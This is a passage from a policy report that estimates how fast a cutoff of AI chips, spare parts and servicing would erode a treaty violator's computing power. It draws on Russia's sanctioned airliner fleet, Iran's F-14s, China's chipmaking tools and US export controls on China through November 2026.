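Halting deliveries reduces the state's relative capacity much more than withdrawing support does. In the first year, a halt leaves the state with 154 fewer chips than it would otherwise have had, compared with 5 to 21 fewer from the loss of support. Withdrawing support reduces absolute capacity faster, because a halt in deliveries takes away nothing the state already owns. If the state has no repair firms, losing support could remove more than half of its computing capacity in three years.

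Even that would probably not stop the state's best models from improving, because it would lose only a quarter of its chips each year, well short of the two-thirds needed to cancel out a threefold gain in training efficiency. If an agreement aims to keep a violator below a fixed level of ability, a ban on service somewhat delays the violator from reaching that level but does not lower the ability it already has.

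Withdrawing support without stopping deliveries would achieve very little, since the state could replace its failed chips with new ones. The case for adding a service ban to a supply cutoff is strongest against a state with a large stock, few technicians and no chip industry. It is weakest against China, which has an active repair trade and whose Huawei chips depend on a Chinese vendor for support.

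Programs written directly for CUDA run only on Nvidia chips, so a company that has built its software on CUDA has a reason to keep buying from Nvidia, which gives the United States some of its influence. Halting deliveries weakens that tie by sending buyers elsewhere. *Nvidia's China-based rival posts 4,300% revenue jump* (Paoli, 2025) reports the rise in sales at the Chinese chip designer Cambricon just as Nvidia announced a quarter with no H20 sales to China. Jensen Huang has long argued that export controls encourage such rivals. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and a 44-fold increase is possible only from a very small base, but one would expect a Chinese rival's sales to rise when Nvidia's deliveries stop.

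Suspicion about remote control alone had a similar effect. In 2025 Chinese officials questioned Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent about why they wanted American processors, according to *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*. Withdrawing software support would go further, because it would affect people who already own Nvidia chips and would otherwise keep writing programs for them. Once they have moved to Huawei's software, threatening to withhold CUDA or offering to restore it would give much less leverage.

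Refusing parts and repairs, by contrast, reduces the number of working chips within months, while owners can keep running their existing programs on the chips that remain. The Chinese repair trade suggests that many will, since owners there paid to have their H100s repaired even though Nvidia's help was unavailable and Huawei's chips were on sale. Suppliers that want to shorten the delay and keep some influence over the violator would do better to withhold parts and engineers first and software updates later.

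## Comparing with embargoes on aircraft and chipmaking machines

No state has yet lost deliveries of AI chips, parts and service all at once, so the attrition rates in the hardware records may not hold under a full cutoff. Some embargoes on other durable equipment have lasted long enough to show how fast a stock wears down. The closest cases are Russia's Western airliners since 2022, Iran's American fighter jets since 1979 and China's chipmaking machines since October 2022.

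### Russia's Airbus and Boeing fleet

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, BIS began requiring a licence to send Russia any aircraft or aircraft part on the US control list. The European Union imposed its own restrictions, and Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying parts and technical help. Russian airlines therefore lost access to new aircraft and to support for their existing ones at the same time.

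Dagaeva's *Turbulent Times* (2023) puts the stock at 1,290 civilian aircraft, 70 per cent of them foreign-made. Those 900 or so foreign aircraft carried 95 per cent of the country's air traffic. Leasing companies impounded 77 of them, leaving about 825, which is close to the 817 foreign-made passenger aircraft that Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Flying blind* (2023) gives for April 2022.

The number of aircraft in service in Russia fell by 17 per cent in 2022, according to the consultants Stewart, Sargent and Franzoni in *Ukraine Sanctions Stifle Russia's Commercial Aviation*. Few of the aircraft withdrawn had broken down. Russia had lost most of its international routes, so airlines stopped flying nearly half their wide-body jets, the large aircraft used for long flights. The whole fleet also flew about 28 per cent fewer hours than in 2019, which reduced the need for maintenance.

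Russian airlines retired 58 aircraft in 2024 because of repair problems, which left 1,138, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russian airlines reduce number of flights over aircraft shortage* (2025). That is a loss of nearly 5 per cent in a year, but the total includes Russian-made aircraft, some of them half a century old. Aviation Week's *Can Russian Air Transport Grow Despite Sanctions Shock* counts only foreign-made airliners with more than 19 seats, of which there were about 620 in February 2025, 16 per cent fewer than three years earlier.

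A fall of 16 per cent to 620 aircraft implies a starting fleet of about 740 and a loss of about 120. If the starting figure includes the 77 impounded jets, about 40 aircraft left service for other reasons in three years, or 2 per cent a year. This fits Aviation Week's statement that airlines withdrew several dozen aircraft because of technical problems, and the rate of 2 to 3 per cent a year in Ukrainska Pravda's *Russians bring back 30-year-old planes due to aircraft shortage* (2026).

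By October 2025 Russian airlines had 1,135 aircraft of all makes and were using 1,088, according to Interfax's *Federal Air Transport Agency expects over 300 airplanes, 200 helicopters to retire* (2025). But an aircraft can stay on the books without flying. In the summer of 2026 Kommersant counted 673 aircraft at the 11 largest airlines and found 130 of them idle. Meduza's *Nearly 20% of Russian airline fleets grounded this summer* (2026) describes this 19 per cent share as twice the normal rate. Combining the idle aircraft above the normal rate with retirements of 2 per cent a year gives a loss of 4 to 5 per cent a year since the embargo began, close to the 4 per cent estimated for AI chips with normal repairs.

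Russia's smaller fleet carried more passengers for a while, with the total rising from 95 million in 2022 to 111.6 million in 2024, when airlines filled more than 96 per cent of their seats at the summer peak. Few seats were left to fill, and Interfax's *Russian airlines see overall passenger traffic fall 2.5%, domestic down 3.8%* (2026) reports that the total fell to 108.9 million in 2025. A state with idle chips could also make up for early losses by using them more. Delta's operators, for example, kept their A100s busy only half the time.

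Forecasts of the fleet's decline have varied widely. In 2023 Dagaeva reported that Russia was expected to have only 70 per cent of its foreign-made aircraft left by 2025, but 84 per cent of the larger ones were still in service in February 2025. The regulator's worst case is that 109 foreign aircraft will retire by 2030, while its own research centre expects 56 per cent of the foreign fleet to be lost. From a fleet of 620, the regulator's worst case implies losses of about 4 per cent a year and the research centre's forecast about 13 per cent.

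### Parts, engines and accidents

Before the war, Russia's largest private airline, S7, bought about 90 per cent of its spare parts from the United States and Europe. *Wings Still Clipped* (Salisbury, 2025) describes how that share fell to 3 per cent. The United Arab Emirates came to supply 30 per cent, Turkey 20 per cent and China 10 per cent, and at one point a fifth of the airline's purchases came from the Maldives. In 2023 a single company registered in Gabon accounted for $1.5 billion of the $2 billion Russia spent on civil aviation parts.

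Parts still reached Russia despite the embargo, but they were more expensive because dealers charged for the risk. Couriers carried one model of navigation unit, which weighs 11 kilograms, in their suitcases, and buyers often paid 1.7 to 2.4 times its market price.

Airlines also took parts from their own aircraft, which the regulator permitted from late 2022. Novaya Gazeta Europe estimated that this practice had probably involved 25 to 30 per cent of the fleet. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Russian aviation near collapse*, two Aeroflot subsidiaries arranged in 2025 to take over eight Boeing cargo aircraft solely to dismantle them, in a deal worth about $130 million and financed by the state's wealth fund.

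Common aircraft of intermediate age did best. All 42 Boeing 737s at the budget airline Pobeda were flying in the summer of 2026. Many of the newest jets were not, because the engine manufacturer, Pratt & Whitney, had found a flaw in the metal of some parts, which had to be removed and inspected early. Russian airlines could not arrange this, and by November 2024 they had grounded 34 of their 66 jets in the Airbus A320neo family, according to The Moscow Times' *Half of Russia's Airbus A320neo Fleet Grounded Amid Engine Problems, Sanctions* (2024). S7, which had many of these jets, had 33 of its 104 aircraft out of service in 2026. A design flaw in a recent AI chip could do similar damage if nobody but the manufacturer could fix it.

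UNITED24 Media's *Sanctions Ground Over a Third of Russia's Long-Haul Passenger Planes* reports that fewer than 60 of Russia's 93 foreign-made wide-body jets were working in February 2026. Wide-bodies make up only about 16 per cent of the world's airliners, so their parts are harder to find and cost more. For the same reason, a state would probably find it easier to maintain many H100s than a few servers of an unusual design.

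Russian airlines had more than 800 malfunctions that caused cancellations or emergency landings between January and late November 2025, about four times as many as in the same months of 2024, according to The Moscow Times' *Incidents Involving Russian Airliners Quadruple in 2025* (2025). The figures come from an online monitoring channel, so better reporting may explain part of the rise. Deaths have not risen similarly, and The Moscow Times' *Is Flying in Russia as Deadly as It Seems* (2026) puts them at about 30 a year over the past decade. The worst crash of 2025 killed 48 people in a Soviet-designed An-24 built in 1976, and investigators suspect crew error.

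Russia has also tried to rent aircraft abroad. In October, Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026) reported that Moscow had proposed leasing Vietnamese aircraft with their crews and maintenance. These would be Airbus or Boeing jets, so Vietnamese airlines that agreed would risk American sanctions. Because of the same risk, friendly countries did not respond when Russia raised such leases earlier. The equivalent for AI chips is renting computing power by remote access, and the Russian case suggests that threatening the companies that offer it with sanctions can be effective.

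### The leased aircraft Russia kept

Western companies owned most of the foreign aircraft and leased them to Russian airlines, so the embargo was also a test of whether owners can take equipment back. The companies demanded the return of 515 aircraft, according to Wilson Center's *Russia's Civil Aviation in the Wake of the Sanctions*. Russia banned the export of leased aircraft and put them on its own register. The 77 jets that the owners impounded were about 15 per cent of the leased aircraft if the 515 include them, and 13 per cent if not.

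The owners still had some leverage over the aircraft that Russia kept. A plane on two countries' registers counts as a safety risk, and even China and Turkey refused to let such planes land, so an airline that wanted to fly abroad had reason to settle. By the end of 2023 Russia had bought 150 of the aircraft, presenting the purchases as insurance settlements because sanctions prohibited ordinary sales. By early 2025 it had used 300 billion roubles (about $3.5 billion) from its wealth fund to clear about 360 from foreign registers.

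Legal owners did not get back equipment that was on the other side's territory, and a plan to lease AI chips instead of selling them would face the same risk. Owners of leased chips would also have less leverage than owners of leased aircraft, because a chip never has to land at a foreign airport and a data center can sell its output over a network. Chips that a state rents in another country's data center are more like the 77 impounded jets, since the owner can cut off access to them.

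### Iran's F-14s

In the 1970s Iran bought 80 F-14s, then among the most advanced fighters in the world, and received 79. The deal included American training for the pilots and ten years' worth of spare parts, according to Michigan Public's *Airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s, ending a long, strange saga* (2026). After the 1979 revolution the American technicians left, and President Carter imposed sanctions, partly to keep F-14 parts out of Iran.

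The embargo's effect was immediate. When Iraq invaded in September 1980, 77 aircraft survived, but most could not fly or had radars that did not work, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Persian Cats*. Iran got about a dozen back into service within days of the first clashes and then tried to keep some 60 working. It had 40 working by 1984 and 25 by 1986. American estimates were lower, at 15 to 20 and sometimes fewer than 10.

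After the war, the decline was much slower. StrategyPage's *The Iranian Air Force Abides* (2015) counted about 30 remaining F-14s, at least 12 of them able to fly, and reported that mechanics had just returned one to service after 14 years on the ground. The analyst Tom Cooper thinks about 10 were working when American and Israeli strikes on Iran began in 2026. The War Zone's *Iranian F-14 Tomcats Meet Their Doom In Israeli Airstrikes* (2026) gives a range from a handful to 25. Satellite images show that the strikes destroyed at least two at their main base.

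If all 79 F-14s delivered are counted as usable at the start, Iran lost about 15 per cent of its usable fleet a year until 1986 and 2 to 3 per cent a year from then until 2015. The first rate overstates the effect of the embargo because it includes aircraft lost in the war. The second is low partly because Iran flew the aircraft less and could take parts from dozens of grounded ones.

Sources disagree about whether Iran ran short of spare parts. Smithsonian magazine rejects the common view that parts were the problem and blames heavy flying and a lack of qualified mechanics. Many Iranian technicians had left with the Americans, and the new government had jailed or killed others. Farzin Nadimi of the Washington Institute, a think tank, says that Iran had large stocks of parts but used them up very quickly. Both could be true, since a stock meant for ten years of peacetime flying would run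 out sooner in a war. The loss of mechanics supports using a much higher attrition rate for a state with few people who can repair AI chips.

Iran also bought parts through brokers and front companies. In 1985 American authorities arrested eight people over parts stolen from the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk and sent to Iran. When the US Navy retired its own F-14s in 2006, the Pentagon had them torn apart to keep their parts from reaching Iran. Suppliers enforcing a chip cutoff would face the same problem on a larger scale, because cloud companies will retire millions of chips that a violator would want to buy second-hand.

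A single missing part could also disable a weapon that otherwise worked. Iran had to stop using the F-14's long-range missile, the Phoenix, in 1986 when it ran out of the thermal batteries the missile needed. The aircraft remained useful, and one or two could make a formation of Iraqi fighters turn back. A retired American F-14 officer believes they "would have no chance" against today's best fighters.

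### Chipmaking machines in China

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chipmaking machines to China. It also barred American citizens, residents and companies from supporting Chinese plants that make advanced chips, unless they had a licence. Within days the American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA pulled engineers out of Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading maker of flash memory. ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers.

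The installed machines are easiest to measure by their production capacity. China's largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, reported capacity equivalent to about 714,000 eight-inch wafers a month at the end of 2022, 806,000 a year later and 948,000 at the end of 2024. Most of those wafers were for older kinds of chip that the American rule did not cover.

The plants the rule did cover also kept producing. In December 2022, after the US put YMTC on a trade blacklist, TrendForce warned that the company might leave the market for its main product by 2024. YMTC stayed, and by early 2025 it was selling a newer, denser generation of memory. SMIC made the 7-nanometre processor for a Huawei phone that went on sale in August 2023, and it makes logic dies for Huawei's Ascend chips.

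The withdrawal of service applied only to Americans, so ASML and Japanese toolmakers could still send engineers of other nationalities. Chinese plants had stocks of parts, and Chinese toolmakers offered replacements for some machines. Deliveries also continued because the rules still allowed the sale of many machines. China spent about $50 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, more than any other country, according to the industry association SEMI. This case is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a full cutoff, but it supports the view that withdrawing service achieves very little while deliveries continue.

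Proposals from 2026, such as the MATCH Act in the United States, would go further and ban servicing. A ban that also bound ASML and the Japanese companies would be much harder for Chinese plants to cope with than the withdrawal of 2022. A lithography machine has moving stages, lasers and optics that need frequent adjustment and regular replacement parts, so it depends on its maker far more than an AI chip does. A service ban would also affect a violator's AI computing slowly, because it would work by reducing the number of new chips the violator could make at home.

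### How the losses compare

The table sets the aircraft cases beside the estimates for AI chips.

| Equipment | Years after the cutoff | Share still usable | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's foreign-made airliners | 3 | 84% | 6% |
| The same, leaving out 77 impounded jets | 3 | 94% | 2% |
| Iran's F-14s | 5 | 51% | 13% |
| Iran's F-14s | 7 | 32% | 15% |
| AI chips with normal repairs | 5 | 82% | 4% |
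| AI chips with only a local repair trade | 5 | 62% | 9% |
| AI chips with almost no repairs | 5 | 24% | 25% |

The Russian figures count aircraft on the books, including idle ones. Even so, Russia, with its skilled mechanics and willing middlemen, had losses close to the estimate for chips with normal repairs. Iran, which lost many of its technicians and fought a war, had losses between the two higher chip estimates. An attrition rate of 25 per cent a year therefore looks pessimistic for any state that can keep some of its technicians. But Iran's experience in 1980 suggests that a sudden loss of staff can idle much of a fleet at first, though some of it can return to service later.

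### Where AI chips differ

Most of the differences between aircraft and AI chips make a chip cutoff take effect more slowly than an aircraft embargo. Aircraft engines wear out with use and need regular overhauls, whereas a chip has no moving parts. The fans and pumps that cool it do wear out, but many manufacturers make them.

Aircraft also stop flying before they fail, because a failure can kill people. In June 2026 Russia's regulator grounded three of Azur Air's nine aircraft after inspections found abnormal engine readings, according to Charter 97's *Russia's Largest Charter Airline Has A Third Of Its Fleet Out* (2026). No regulator does this for AI chips, and an operator can run a faulty chip until it stops working, though some jobs will crash or return wrong results.

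Chips are also easier to smuggle than aircraft. Russia's dealers could bring in parts but hardly any whole airliners, and Salisbury counts 11 aircraft added to a fleet of 865 since the war began. Smugglers had moved hundreds of thousands of AI chips to China by the end of 2025. They would therefore probably get new chips as well as spare parts past a cutoff.

A large stock also helps the violator because it provides more machines to strip for parts. Iran had 79 F-14s to strip, and about two-thirds of its fleet was out of action in 1986. A state with thousands of identical servers can find matching parts far more easily, but its technicians can't replace an AI chip's logic die as they could an aircraft's engine.

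The delay is shorter when newer equipment improves rapidly, at least for a state that wants to keep up with rivals. An old Boeing 737 carries as many passengers as it did before the embargo, and Russian airlines mostly serve a domestic market where no foreign airline competes with them. AI chips fall far behind newer ones within a few years, whereas the F-14 took decades.

The delay may also be shorter for large training runs. An airline that loses a third of its fleet can still run the other two-thirds of its flights, but one failed chip can halt a large training run. A state whose chips fail often could therefore lose the ability to do its largest runs while most of its chips still work, although it could still use them for smaller runs and inference.

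## Comparing with the chip restrictions on China since 2022

The closest case involving AI chips is China, where the United States has restricted sales since October 2022. Chinese companies kept using the restricted chips they already owned, so their experience is evidence of how much a country can do with the chips it already has. It is weaker evidence about a full cutoff, because foreign AI chips have kept reaching China.

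### How the restrictions differ from a treaty punishment

Under a treaty, suppliers would stop deliveries because a state had broken a rule. China had broken no agreement on AI chips when BIS imposed its controls in October 2022. BIS wanted to keep advanced computing out of Chinese military and intelligence work, and it named no step China could take to have the controls lifted. The controls can therefore show how a cutoff affects a country's computing power, but not whether the threat of one would make a government keep its promises.

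The restrictions also came in steps. Between steps, Chinese companies stockpiled chips, and Nvidia designed weaker ones that the latest rule still allowed. The US government later relaxed some of the rules. A treaty cutoff would presumably be sudden and apply to every AI chip, so the effect of the American controls is best treated as a minimum estimate of its effect.

### Four years of changing rules

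| Date | Decision | What happened to deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US requires licences to sell China the fastest AI chips, including the A100 and H100 | Nvidia sells the A800 and H800 instead |
| October 2023 | The US extends the controls to the A800 and H800 | Nvidia designs the much slower H20 |
| April 2025 | The US restricts the H20 too | Legal H20 sales stop |
| July 2025 | The US allows the H20 again | The Chinese government restricts imports |
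| January 2026 | BIS agrees to consider H200 sales case by case | Nvidia ships the first H200s in August |
| November 2026 | Nvidia announces that it has stopped these shipments; BIS restricts remote access | Licensed sales end, and server makers suspend shipments to Southeast Asia |

The first rule barely reduced the computing power that China could buy. It covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia sold China versions with slower links, the A800 and H800. These did arithmetic about as fast as the A100 and H100 they replaced, and each counts as the same number of H100-equivalents. The chips delivered legally became much weaker only after October 2023, with the H20, which counts as about 0.15 of an H100.

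American rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The H200 has the same TPP but more and faster memory.

In January 2026 Washington loosened the controls. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the agency would refuse licences for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory speed below a set limit. An exporter had to certify that the sales would not delay American orders, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test samples. The exporter could send China and Macau no more than half as many of a given chip as it had shipped to American customers.

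BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites outside China, so a Chinese company had a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in Beijing than for one in Malaysia. This works against a supplier that might later want to cut the company off, because the supplier has far more influence over a data center in Malaysia.

Nvidia shipped its first H200s to China in August, more than seven months after the rule, but still expected no data center revenue there (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). It then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced a halt to these shipments on 17 November without giving a reason or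 saying whether it was permanent.

The American government had not withdrawn its approval, so the halt was apparently Nvidia's own decision. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Nvidia's new board chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that national security was causing major changes in the company's market. A supplier can evidently stop deliveries without a government order if it considers the trade too politically risky.

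At roughly $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 H200s, or less than 3 per cent of the 3 million H100-equivalents that China probably had in mid-2026. A year of sales at that rate would have added about 10 per cent. The halt therefore somewhat slows the growth of China's stock, but its effect on the total will be hard to see for some time.

### What Chinese developers did with the chips they held

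DeepSeek is the clearest example. According to its technical report, the company trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s in about two months. It released the model in December 2024, 14 months after the United States banned sales of the H800 to China. Its engineers partly compensated for the slow links between the chips by reserving some of each chip's processors to manage traffic between machines.

Those 2,048 chips were about 0.1 per cent of China's computing power at the end of 2025. At an attrition rate of 4 per cent a year, DeepSeek would lose about 80 of them each year, and even a small reserve could cover the loss for several years. Attrition would therefore take a very long time to stop China from training models of that size.

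Other developers also economised. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence analysts found that American companies use their plentiful Nvidia chips to maximise performance, while Chinese companies work more efficiently and may give up some performance. The chip shortage gave Chinese engineers a strong reason to improve their methods.

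Chinese developers are also buying domestic chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) cites people familiar with the project, who say DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips there. According to Huawei's announced specification, the chip is about half as fast as the H100 with 8-bit numbers, so the cluster would equal about 80,000 H100-equivalents, or about one quarter of licensed H200 sales.

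### The gap in models and in computing power

Chinese models have come close to American ones on test scores. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9 per cent in May 2026 and 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, reported a gap of about 3 per cent in October. These figures probably understate the real gap, because scores can converge when the best models are near the top of a test.

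A gap in time is easier to interpret. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, forecast in late November that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. Ahmed blames a crackdown on distillation as well as export controls. Distillation is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which lets a developer copy some of the results of a rival's computing without owning the chips.

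The gap in computing power is much larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. The campus is one of the largest AI data centers in China, with up to 286 megawatts for AI equipment, but it has only about 7 per cent of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

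Epoch AI estimates from customs data that the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China overall, but Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much as Horinger. This suggests that China is further behind at its biggest sites, which matter most for the largest training runs.

A sevenfold gap in computing power is consistent with a gap of about nine months in models. Suppose a country's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and better methods make each operation three to six times as effective each year. The effective computing power it can put into a model then grows 7.5- to 15-fold a year, and it makes up a sevenfold deficit in about 9 to 12 months. This assumes that Chinese developers learn new methods as soon as American ones do and devote the same share of their chips to their best model.

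If a full cutoff held China's computing power constant, China could progress only through better methods and would need 13 to 21 months to match today's American models. Even a strict cutoff might therefore add only 4 to 9 months, though the Americans would be further ahead by then.

Chinese models might also owe some of their quality to American ones. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China could achieve with its own computing power, researchers and data from what it gets through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other American sources. They ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. Under an agreement that slowed everyone, Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to learn from, so today's small gap may overstate what they could achieve with their chips alone.

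### Where China's computing power came from

Little of China's stock of AI accelerators dates from before the controls. If the world's stock had grown 2.5-fold a year to reach 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, it would have been about 1.3 million at the end of 2022. The actual figure was probably lower because growth was faster in 2023. Even if China had a quarter of the world's stock at the end of 2022, it had at most about 320,000 H100-equivalents.

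At an attrition rate of 4 per cent a year, about 280,000 of those would still have been working in mid-2026, less than a tenth of what China actually had. The rest came from several sources, and a cutoff would affect each differently.

| Source | Approximate size in H100-equivalents | Under a full cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Chips installed by the end of 2022 | At most 320,000 | Keep running |
| H20s bought in 2024 and 2025 | 220,000 | Keep running |
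| Licensed sales, August to October 2026 | 80,000 | Keep running, but no more arrive |
| Chips smuggled in by the end of 2025 | 660,000 | Keep running, and smugglers may bring more |
| Huawei's production in 2026 | About 600,000 | Continues, but falls if Huawei runs short of foreign memory |
| Chips rented abroad | No reliable count | Foreign governments can end access |

The rows do not add up to China's total, mainly because there are no good figures for its purchases of A800s and H800s or for Huawei's earlier output. They still show that China's computing power grew roughly tenfold under the restrictions because it kept getting new chips, so its experience is not evidence that a country can increase its computing power using only the chips it already has.

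A perfect cutoff in October 2022 would not have stopped China from training powerful models either. The 280,000 surviving H100-equivalents would be enough for more than a hundred clusters as large as the one DeepSeek used for V3. If the world had instead agreed to ban training runs of that size, China would already have had more than enough chips to break the ban.

### The rule of November 2026

For years, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they were barred from importing. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that BIS decided in 2009 that its export rules did not cover providing computing power over a network, and confirmed this in 2014. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 largely closes this route for big customers.

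The licence threshold is 12 million units of TPP, or about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster notes that this limit applies to a group of linked data centers as well as to a single one, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's work among its connected sites. The rule also covers companies based in Macau and the other countries under an American arms embargo.

The threshold is far too high for the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. At the speed they assume, 760 H100s would reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days. Even at the slower speed of DeepSeek's chips in training V3, they would take about seven weeks. BIS also exempts recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, whatever their size.

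The rule also requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies' data centres there are exempt if the exporters file reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists import restrictions and tighter chip controls among the threatened penalties for countries that tolerate evasion.

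Shipments already under way have 30 days to arrive, until 21 December according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Data centers that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS says those that continue without one "face future export restrictions".

The penalty for these data centers is therefore itself a supply cutoff. An operator that expects to buy more American chips has good reason to drop its Chinese customers, but one that already has all the chips it wants has less reason to. Operators also face some legal risk because BIS made claims about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were lawful, though Morrison Foerster considers these claims contestable.

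Companies reacted well before the deadlines. Morales (2026) reports in *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* that Nvidia told server makers to suspend shipments to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia. Nanos and colleagues report that data center operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks had put loans for related projects on hold. The rule allows licensed exports to all four countries, so these companies went further than it required.

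AIAIAI.FYI reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business has been delayed or cancelled since the rule. At October's average price of $2.74 an hour, that would rent about 520,000 H100s for one year or 175,000 for three. The estimate does not show how much of the business came from Chinese customers, but it suggests that Chinese companies could lose access to a lot of computing power.

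### Rented chips and owned chips

A country can lose rented chips much faster than its own. A country that uses 100 chips, 70 at home and 30 rented in data centers abroad, would have about 69 left if the foreign operators ended their contracts after 90 days. If all 100 were at home, falling to 69 would take almost nine years at an attrition rate of 4 per cent a year, and nearly four years at 9 per cent.

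A Chinese company that owns chips abroad is little safer from a cutoff than one that rents them. If it has its own data center in Malaysia, for example, it depends on the Malaysian government, which depends on American suppliers. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may also build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. Those sites are among the easiest for the American government to cut off because it could shut them down directly, even though allowing them looks like a gap in the controls.

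The threat also has limits. With 90 days' notice, a company could use 10,000 H100-equivalents to complete a training run about 26 times the size of DeepSeek-V3's. It could then copy the trained model home over the network and run it on its own chips. The 90-day period gives businesses time to comply with a new rule, but a cutoff meant to punish a treaty violation would have to end access at once.

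Rented chips also keep working for other users after a rental ends. If operators in Southeast Asia sell their chips, smugglers may buy some and take them to China, where no foreign government can switch them off. Suppliers that end a rental contract would need to track where the chips go next.

The November rule will also push some work back to China. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may train their models at home and run them abroad. The controls would then have less effect on training, which most proposed agreements would limit, and more on the services Chinese companies sell to foreign customers.

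### A slow success or a push for Chinese chips

On one reading, the restrictions have worked, but slowly. Nvidia told investors in 2023 that China had historically provided 20 to 25 per cent of its data center revenue. A similar share of the world's computing power in mid-2026 would have been 6.4 to 8 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what China had. Part of this shortfall would probably have happened anyway, because American cloud companies have increased their spending so fast. Even so, the controls seem to have greatly reduced China's share of the world's computing power in under four years, despite smuggling, sales of weaker export chips and rented computing power.

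Critics of the chip restrictions argue that they mainly sped up Chinese chipmaking. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of new AI computing power, sales at Huawei's smaller rival Cambricon have risen sharply, and DeepSeek is planning to build a very large cluster without Nvidia chips. The Chinese government's restrictions on H20 imports also support this argument.

The critics are probably right that the controls gave Chinese buyers a reason to choose domestic chips, but probably wrong that this has made up for the lost imports. Huawei's roughly 600,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 cover only a small part of a shortfall of 3 to 5 million. China was also building up its chip industry before the controls, and Huawei launched its first Ascend training chip in 2019.

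The growth of Chinese chipmaking matters for an agreement even if it never catches up with Nvidia. Each chip that China can make for itself reduces what a later cutoff could withhold. Controls imposed before an agreement encourage Chinese production, so they reduce the leverage that would enforce it. The size of this loss depends largely on high-bandwidth memory, the part that Chinese chipmakers have most trouble replacing. If Chinese companies learn to make enough of it, the controls will have helped to create a supplier that no foreign government can cut off.

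## Working out whether a cutoff can punish a breach in time

Smuggling, rented chips and weaker export models all softened the restrictions on China, so the effect of a complete cutoff has to be worked out from a hypothetical case. Suppose a state has 1 million H100-equivalents in its data centers and another 100,000 in storage, and it breaks an agreed compute limit. Its suppliers then stop delivering chips and parts, nobody smuggles any in, and the state makes none itself. Smuggling or domestic production would delay the cutoff's effect further, so a cutoff that is too slow in this case would also be too slow in those.

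### Adding up the delay

The delay has five parts, which follow one another:

delay = detection + decision + grace period + stockpile + decline

Detection is the time other states need to discover the breach, and decision is the time they need to agree on a response. The grace period is the time during which suppliers may still complete earlier orders. Stockpile is how long stored chips can replace failed ones and keep the working stock at its original size. Decline is the time from then until the breaching state has too few chips to do what the cutoff is meant to prevent, either because its chips have failed or because rivals have pulled ahead.

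An agreement's procedures largely determine the first three parts. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council orders an inspection of a suspected site, the host must let inspectors in within 24 hours. Members must update their chip registers at least every 90 days.

The table gives rough estimates based on these rules, assuming that inspectors catch a hidden breach when the next register comes in, that the Council needs about a week after hearing the explanation, and that suppliers get 30 days to finish shipments, as they did under the American rule of November 2026.

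| Part of the delay | Open breach | Hidden breach |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | None | 90 days |
| Decision | 14 days | 14 days |
| Grace period | 30 days | 30 days |
| Total before deliveries stop | 44 days | 134 days |

The 90 days could easily be too short, because a register lists only what a state declares. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a determined state could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Detecting such a site could take years, and the rest of the calculation would then hardly matter.

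Deliveries continue during these weeks. If the state's stock was tripling every year, it would grow by 14 per cent in 44 days and by half in 134 days. At that rate, the state would receive more chips during six weeks of procedure than it had in storage. If the agreement held growth to 10 per cent a year, the stock would grow by only about 1 and 4 per cent over the same periods. For simplicity, the 1 million installed and 100,000 stored chips are the numbers on the day deliveries stop.

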